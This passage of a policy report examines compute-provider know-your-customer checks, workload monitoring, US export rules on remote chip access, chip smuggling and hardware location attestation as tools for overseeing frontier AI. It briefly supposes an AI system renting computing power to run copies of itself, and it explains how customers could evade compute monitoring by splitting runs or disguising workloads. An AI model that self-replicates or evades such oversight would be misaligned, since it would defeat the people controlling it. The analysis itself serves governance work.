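Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, develop in detail a proposal that providers should check these customers, and credit Microsoft with an early version. A know-your-customer check, borrowed from banking, verifies who a customer is and sometimes what the service is for. At the time, American cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before supplying advanced computing power. Egan and Heim wanted providers to check customers using more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

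They preferred this to relying on chip sales alone because a seller can't take back a chip, while a provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time. They also considered that an AI system might try to rent computing power, for instance to run copies of itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would make this harder.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extended the proposal and divided the provider's possible work into four functions.

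Securing means protecting the model and its training data from theft and attack. The provider guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, isolates customers from one another and runs firewalls. The customer controls its staff's access and protects its data. Heim and colleagues judged that these measures probably suffice against opportunistic attackers if the customer also does its part, but not against persistent, well-resourced experts.

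That limit matters for the American review, in which a covered model may wait up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. If somebody steals the parameters during the wait, the partners lose their head start. Hostile governments have the strongest motive to steal them, and ordinary cloud security is weakest against such attackers.

Record keeping requires little new work, since providers already store usage data for billing. If they kept the data long enough, investigators could find out after an incident who had rented which machines, and nobody would have to examine the records until there was a reason to.

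Verifying is a more active role, in which the provider confirms the customer's identity and compares what the customer declares with how the machines were used. For example, if a developer claims to have trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider could check whether the pattern of use fits. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

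Enforcing means refusing, slowing or withdrawing access. A provider could do this under its own terms of service or on a government's instruction. For instance, it could decline to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Closing an account is routine, but according to the 2024 assessment, a provider could not stop one particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. A government that wanted every provider to stop running a dangerous open-weight model would therefore be asking them to inspect their customers' machines.

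### How to measure work without reading it

Identity checks, workload classification and compute accounting depend mostly on information that providers already hold.

An identity check starts with registration documents and payment details. Heim and colleagues think it feasible if the provider is rigorous and concentrates on customers who use a lot of computing power. Confirming a company's name is easier than finding out who controls it and who its customers are. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US agencies are investigating over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. A check that only confirmed Megaspeed's name and Singapore address would not have revealed its customers or who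 controls it.

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running, mainly whether they are training a large model or serving a finished one to users (inference). In training, thousands of chips stay busy on one task for weeks and send each other large, regular bursts of data as they exchange results after every step. In inference, requests are mostly independent of one another, and the load rises and falls with demand. A provider can observe these patterns without opening any files.

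Heim and colleagues rate this as likely feasible for large-scale training and inference, based on their analysis of the data available to cloud providers. They list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. A customer could disguise a training run by varying the load or adding pointless traffic, though wasting chip time is expensive at this scale.

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a job has used by multiplying the number of chips by the time and by the speed of each chip. Egan and Heim point out that providers already have the first two figures because they bill customers by the chip-hour. Speed is harder to estimate because chips rarely reach their published maximum. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a real run might sustain 40% of that. A provider that used the published maximum would then overestimate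 the total by a factor of 2.5. Such an estimate can still show that a customer stayed below a threshold, but a provider needs measurements of how busy the chips were before accusing a customer of crossing it.

None of these methods shows what a model can do. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a provider cannot confirm which data a developer used, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. They hope "confidential computing" will eventually help by letting customers prove such facts about a job without revealing the job. For now, a provider could tell reviewers that someone has probably trained a very large model, but the reviewers would still have to find out whether the model is good at breaking into computers.

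### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

The proposals set their thresholds in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a customer plans a run of exactly that size, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

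10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. No provider would overlook a customer spending that much.

Now suppose the customer splits the run equally among three providers. Each supplies about 23 million chip-hours and counts 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold. None of them has anything to report, although the customer has trained a model that the threshold is meant to cover.

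A customer can split a training run across three sites by using them one after another. It can rent 100,000 chips from one provider for ten days, save the partly trained model, and continue with the next provider. The saved file is large, but moving it is easy compared with the training. Using all three sites at once would be difficult, because large training runs needed chips in one place when Heim and colleagues wrote.

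Lowering the reporting threshold helps only up to a point. If each provider reports customers who use more than T FLOP, a customer with n providers can use almost n × T without being reported. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over ten providers, each would have to report customers at 10^25 FLOP, and the reports would then include many customers who are far from the frontier. But few companies can rent out 100,000 chips for ten days, which keeps n fairly small.

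A better approach would be for every provider to report its large customers to one office, which would add up the totals. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise and aggregate their reports for this reason. Egan and Heim also ask for government guidance on antitrust law, since competitors who share information about customers can get into legal trouble. The office would have to recognise that three accounts belong to the same customer, so the accuracy of its totals would depend on the identity checks. A system that matched accounts by name would fail to link three subsidiaries with unrelated names.

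Officials in the United States would often learn nothing new from such an alert, because the few companies that train models of this size are well known, and several already talk to the government voluntarily. The alert would be more useful for spotting a developer unknown to officials, or one that had decided to skip the voluntary review.

### Why the threshold misses misuse

A training threshold applies while someone is building a model, but most of the danger the American review covers comes later. The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview allow a rough comparison, because the institute gave the model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to take over a simulated company network.

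A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters to process each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An attempt that uses all 100 million tokens needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP, one five-millionth of the threshold. At the speed assumed above, one chip could do the work in 14 hours. Real services run less efficiently and the model might be much larger, but even if this estimate is a hundred times too low, the attack would still be 50,000 times below the threshold and, on rented machines, would look like any small customer's job.

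Both papers leave this problem aside. Egan and Heim exclude inference, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, though they add that the same functions could help if a government wanted to regulate those services. These exclusions were reasonable because the papers were concerned with who was building frontier models. But they mean that the best-developed proposals for cloud oversight contain little about the cyber misuse that worries American officials in 2026.

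The useful evidence of misuse is in customers' requests, such as which flaw a customer asks about and whose network the model is probing. The company that operates the finished model, either the cloud provider or the developer, has that evidence. Here too, a customer can split the work, sending some requests through a cloud platform and others straight to the developer, so that each company sees only fragments that look harmless. The companies could combine their evidence, as they could with training runs, but they would have to share what customers wrote, which is much more sensitive than a count of chip-hours.

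### The attempts to write customer checks into law

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of Executive Order 14110. Heim and colleagues describe these provisions as requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a highly capable model. Neither requirement covered domestic customers, and Heim and colleagues recommend extending both to those who train frontier models.

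Commerce had not issued a final version of the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the reporting duty, but the identity checks also rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

Later attempts have relied mainly on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for nearly twenty years cloud companies worked on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department supported this view in its guidance, on the grounds that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

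A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it was not allowed to buy. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The contract was reportedly worth up to $100 million, and the chips were bought only after the Indonesian operator found its Chinese customer.

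The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by giving Commerce power over remote access as well as shipments. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and two Republican and two Democratic senators back a Senate version. Commerce could require a licence where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. On 17 November, Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) still described the act as proposed legislation. It relayed a CNBC report, which Reuters could not verify, that Nvidia had warned customers the act might expose them to legal action.

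A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse of their services. One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report. The bill suggests that providers had no general duty to report suspected misuse in mid-2026, and that some may have doubted whether they were allowed to.

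Commerce also began requiring customer checks for some chip sales. An export rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January requires companies applying for certain licences to show that the recipient will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list any remote users located in, or with a parent company headquartered in, one of eight places, including China and Russia.

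### The November 2026 rule

In mid-November, Commerce went much further without waiting for Congress. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented. It has applied since 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

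The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose own or parent's headquarters are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The operator of a foreign data centre also needs a licence if it later serves such a customer with chips it already has.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the speed in the worked example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers far smaller customers than the earlier proposals did. Because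 the rule counts the capacity a customer can use, not the operations it has performed, the operator can apply the limit on the day it signs the contract. INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips would have been well over the limit.

Suppliers must also check how the data centre screens its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department expects suppliers to keep records of this screening, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by Chinese and other restricted parties. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before going ahead.

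The rule only partly addresses splitting. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share computing resources or workloads. A customer who runs one job across several sites would probably fall under it, but someone who rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators and runs separate jobs might not. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. To apply this exemption, operators have to know what the customer's chips are doing, which they can't learn by counting chips.

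The rule also does not cover everyone who might train a dangerous model. It applies according to where a company is headquartered, so an American or British developer can rent any amount of computing power. A Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States also appears to fall outside the rule, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The 2024 proposal on foreign customers, which was designed for American providers, would have covered that case.

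Commerce's legal authority to regulate remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the department had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to gain that authority. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Commerce now maintains that supplying such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance or its request to Congress, so a company that challenged the rule in court would have a decent argument.

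The government also shows signs of internal disagreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that someone else wrote their rules, and WilmerHale reads the phrase as evidence of a split between departments.

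The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the repeal also removes a control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models.

Congress could still settle the question of authority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push by both parties to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties support adding some restrictions. One candidate, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

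| Measure | Customers covered | Effect on providers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American providers | Verify identity, report large training runs | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Obtain a licence where Commerce requires one | Passed by the House, not yet law |
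| Cloud Security Act | Customers suspected of misuse | May report to Commerce voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Commerce rule, November 2026 | Companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Check ownership, obtain a licence above about 750 H100 chips | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

### Confidentiality, evasion and cost

Cloud customers expect that nobody is monitoring what they do on the machines they rent. Heim and colleagues argue that the checks they consider feasible need only the customer's identity, chip-hours and basic hardware measurements, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's protect individuals more than companies. They also concede that governments could misuse reporting duties, and warn that some measures proposed by 2024 might be too broad.

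Their reply works well for compute accounting, since the provider already needs compute figures to bill customers. But a competitor can use the size and timing of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model, and the biggest cloud providers compete with some of the developers they host. Giving the figures to a government office instead of to other providers would reduce that risk.

The November rule calls for more than the papers did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. A reseller has a commercial reason to keep its client list from the operator, but without that list the operator cannot rule out that the end user is a restricted company.

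The more serious objection is that customers can evade American checks by renting from non-American providers or buying their own machines. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds partly because it would push Chinese firms towards domestic or other suppliers. Heim and colleagues accept that a scheme will succeed only if other countries adopt it. The November rule responds to this problem by attaching obligations to American chips wherever they are. It works only while foreign operators want those chips enough to accept the conditions, and it cannot cover Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips.

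Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own private data centres, such as Meta, so that no company could avoid them by calling the work internal. This would close the gap in theory, but it would lose the main advantage of using a cloud provider, which is that someone other than the developer does the counting. A company that trains on its own chips would report on itself, as developers do under the voluntary framework.

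Checking customers would cost little under the original proposals, because very few customers train at 10^26 FLOP and verifying the identity of someone who spends $139 million is a trivial expense. Cost is a bigger concern under the November threshold. At the same assumed price, 750 chips cost about $13 million a year, which many more customers can afford, and the operator must also look into those customers' ownership and clients. Law firms earn money from compliance work, so they are not neutral judges of this burden. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so firmer evidence of the cost should start to appear early next year.

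## What can a chip maker control after a sale?

Unlike a cloud provider, a chip maker usually sells its product outright, and the buyer can then ship it abroad, rent it out or resell it. Even so, the November rule on remote access relies on chip suppliers to find out whom a data centre serves, and Congress is close to requiring exported AI chips to include a way of showing their location.

### Who knows where a chip goes

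Nvidia and AMD design processors and sell them to many customers. Nvidia is the market leader, and MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached a record $81.6 billion. Broadcom also designs custom chips for particular companies, including OpenAI, so it knows from the start who will use those chips.

Nvidia often doesn't know where its chips end up, because server makers build them into computers and sell those to cloud companies, data centres or resellers. When senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December, he said chips got to China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026).

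TSMC, which manufactures most of these processors, knows who placed each order and what the design is, but it can be wrong about who is behind the order. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, reports that TSMC is under investigation because its chips were found in the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. Tracking finished Nvidia chips would not prevent such orders, because Huawei's processor is not an Nvidia product.

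The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and is the only supplier of the type used for the most advanced chips. It sells few machines, and its engineers service them on site, so it has a good idea of where they are. It can also withhold maintenance. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a bill called the Match Act that would make use of customers' reliance on this maintenance. An earlier draft would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require US permission. The change matters to ASML because it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

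An equipment maker keeps more control after a sale than a chip designer does, because a lithography machine needs regular servicing from its maker, while a processor can run for years without any.

### Licences for sales to China

The main control before a sale is the export licence. The United States has banned exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since September 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Sellers need a Commerce Department licence for many other destinations, and the department can attach conditions. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

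A month later, Trump loosened policy on China by deciding to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, with 25% going to the US government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. Lau and colleagues add that none of the chips had shipped by May.

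MLex reported in May that the Chinese government had yet to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, although the US Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

Congress wants to take some of these decisions away from the president. As of 4 December, Eastland's sources expected the annual defence bill to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described a version with a permanent ban.

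Nvidia also sets its own conditions. In November the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) notes that sales staff gave this instruction verbally and that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

### How much hardware smugglers have moved

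Huang long denied there was a problem. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in June, Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted his claim that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By December he had changed his position. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law.

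Warren's letter lists Justice Department cases involving $160 million in exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips, and $510 million in diverted servers. In the largest known case, prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro in March, including a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that the servers in that case were worth around $2.5 billion. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. These sums may overlap, and most come from allegations that no court has tested.

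Smuggling on the scale of the Super Micro case could supply a frontier developer. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million on the Chinese grey market, nearly double the US list price. If the servers in the Super Micro case cost $500,000 and held eight chips each, $2.5 billion would have bought 5,000 servers with 40,000 chips. Even at the speed assumed earlier for the older H100, 40,000 chips would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

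Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, shows how hard it is for a supplier to check on chips it has sold. The non-profit C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Buying hardware is legal, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told reporters earlier this year that Nvidia had studied the company's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. At the December hearing he described a less complete check, saying that customers often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes." Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

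Both accounts could be true, because a count of installed chips leaves out the ones still in boxes. But an inspector most needs to see the boxed hardware, since uninstalled computers are the easiest to move. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November, after Nvidia had already sold them the hardware.

Informants can report smuggling that inspections miss. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected in smuggling cases. Paying informants requires no new technology and could expose fraud by people who know how to deceive a tracking system.

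### How a chip proves its identity

No one can rely on a chip's location reports unless the chip can prove its identity. During manufacture, the maker stores a private key, a secret number, in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read. A server can then send the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with the private key and returns. The server checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and because the random number is new, the reply can't be a recording of an earlier one.

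The next step is to protect the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts it up and controls its basic functions. The maker signs each version, and the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. Without this check, an owner could install a version that returns false answers.

Remote attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its own state. As the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware and settings it has loaded. When a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the fingerprint together with that number. The server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A match shows that a genuine chip is running unmodified firmware, provided nobody has extracted its signing key. It normally doesn't show which AI model the customer has loaded.

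A maker could go further and build chips that it can disable remotely. One method is to send a signed shutdown order, which works only if it reaches the chip. Another is to issue a permit that expires, after which the chip stops working unless it receives a new one. An expiring permit would stop a chip that a smuggler keeps offline, but it would also stop an honest customer's chips if the maker's permit service failed.

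### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

Location verification adds a clock to the exchange. A server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the time covers the journey in both directions:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't pass for a nearby one.

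Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave links could exceed the distance limit calculated for fibre. A cautious inspector would use the larger distance calculated for radio.

| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance through air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
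| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

How useful the result is depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be there, but one that takes 20 milliseconds could be. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, and the chip may take longer than that just to sign the reply. Using servers in several cities would help, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

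Dorsey (2026), who supports mandatory checks, points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100. The demonstration shows that the timing works, but not that the method would withstand a smuggler with a well-equipped laboratory, who might try to extract the key from the chip.

The test also has limits that better engineering would not remove. A chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in its box gives no reply, so the test can't distinguish a chip in a warehouse in Malaysia from one running offline in Shenzhen, and an inspector has to visit. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip. It would not detect the change described in TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri*, where a server stays in the same room while its operator rents it to a different customer.

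### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has software that does part of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 mainly as a tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that collects telemetry and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program is open source and can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia developed a way to estimate a chip's location from telemetry and network delays.

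The software works with three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid mentions cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million case that Warren cites, belong to the older Hopper generation. If these chips' reports lack attestation, a dishonest operator could falsify them more easily.

Nvidia at first made its Fleet Intelligence software optional. It then required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, the day before Huang testified to House lawmakers, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* explains that Nvidia would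 also continue to inspect customers' sites, and that customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits.

Nvidia claims that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. It has not said how many should be covered, so outsiders cannot work out the share. For comparison, Commerce had licensed almost nine times as many chips for Chinese buyers alone. Nvidia has not announced a start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

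Nvidia can't make an operator keep the program running, but it can refuse to sell that operator the next generation of chips, which is the most likely penalty. This gives it real influence over companies that plan to grow, but almost none over a shell company set up to buy one shipment and disappear. Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). That is true, but it is less persuasive now that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations. A person familiar with those investigations told reporters that Nvidia was cooperating and was not a target.

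### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks a legal requirement. The original Senate bill required location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House version dates from 15 May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

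The most detailed later text is an amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

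Despite the bill's reputation, this text does not insist on electronic tracking. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted server, as in the example above
- another method that gives Commerce significant confidence

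Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. The register may be the most useful part, because it would link each chip's location to its user. The security requirements would not apply to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, or to chips in the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and if other export powers had failed to deal with foreign competition.

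*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, makes two good criticisms of the committee's version. The audits are "periodic" and need not be random, so an operator who knows the date can prepare, and the deadlines are long. The June text has both weaknesses. It gives Commerce two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, which is close to leaving the matter to a future administration in a field that moves this quickly.

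Industry has mainly objected that the technology is not ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, claims that Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own, but the November announcement makes it much more credible, because a company is unlikely to require its customers to use something infeasible.

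The Act is now close to passing. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. Eastland's sources said the three bills had changed little, but the final text was not yet public. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for more than half a century.

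### The dispute over built-in disabling

In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the company reasoned that hackers could use the same access, so a secret backdoor is never a good one.

The security risk is a strong argument against remote disabling, because whoever stole the key that signs shutdown orders could stop thousands of chips at once, including those that run services for hospitals and banks. It is a much weaker argument against a location check whose code customers can read. The check adds software that may contain flaws, but it doesn't give anyone the power to turn the chip off.

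China, by contrast, worries that the US government could use such features against Chinese buyers. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The suspicion is understandable, since American lawmakers were proposing to track exported chips. But Beijing also has a commercial motive, as it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in 2025 to support domestic suppliers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of its complaint is about security and how much is about helping Chinese chip makers.

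The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that this distrust will spread to other customers. It warned that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters reply that verification can work without a kill switch, and the June text partly supports them. It states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which limits a chip to certain places) or physical changes to hardware. A suspicious buyer would notice, however, that this wording does not ban these features.

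Some supporters have their own commercial interest. GeoComply, which sells location verification, signed a letter backing the bill.

### What hardware checks add to a model's review

A chip maker cannot tell reviewers whether a model is good at finding vulnerabilities, because chip telemetry covers only the hardware's condition, identity and perhaps location. An official with a perfect register would know, for example, that a company in Johor has 5,000 Blackwell chips, but would still have to ask what the company is doing with them.

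The register would also mostly leave out the chips relevant to the American review. The voluntary framework covers models that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic submit, while the June text exempts chips inside the United States. Tracking could help find an unknown foreign developer with a large cluster, but that developer would not have to let the US government test its model.

Export controls might still help the review indirectly, because a chip shortage could slow some of the developers trying to catch up and give defenders more of a head start. But if the Act becomes law this month, its first requirements may not apply until December 2027, and Anthropic expected many other developers to have matched Claude Mythos Preview by then.

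Tracking would also do little about attackers who already have a model, because they can work with few chips. Controls that might stop a shipment of 40,000 chips will often miss a few dozen. In the earlier example, one chip could supply the computing power for a simulated network attack in 14 hours. The Vanguard USA mentions an October report that tied 32 restricted B300 chips to China Telecom through an exposed monitoring tool. At the same assumed speed, 32 chips could power more than 50 such attempts a day.

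Officials could use remote attestation more directly, to check that machines have genuine chips and unmodified firmware before anyone loads a covered model's parameters onto them for the government's review. This would make some kinds of theft harder without requiring the chip maker to learn anything about the model. Outsiders don't know whether the unpublished framework includes such a check.

### The maker's own software

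A better reason for chip makers to take part in the review is that other companies depend on their software. A chip's driver runs with extensive privileges, so a flaw in it may let an ordinary program take over the whole machine. If several cloud customers share that machine, one might then reach another's data, including a frontier model's parameters if they are stored there.

Only the maker can sign new firmware that its chips will accept, and much of the code is closed, so the argument for giving chip makers early access is the same as for Microsoft or Apple. This argument doesn't justify giving them information about what a model's users are doing, because they don't need it to patch a driver.

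Even a patch released quickly takes time to reach the machines. Data-centre operators may have to restart servers to install it, and they are reluctant to interrupt a training run that has occupied thousands of chips for weeks. Owners of smuggled chips have another reason to refuse updates, because new firmware might include a location check. Without the updates, their machines would keep the old flaws, and anyone renting them would be exposed too.

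## What do cybersecurity companies add?

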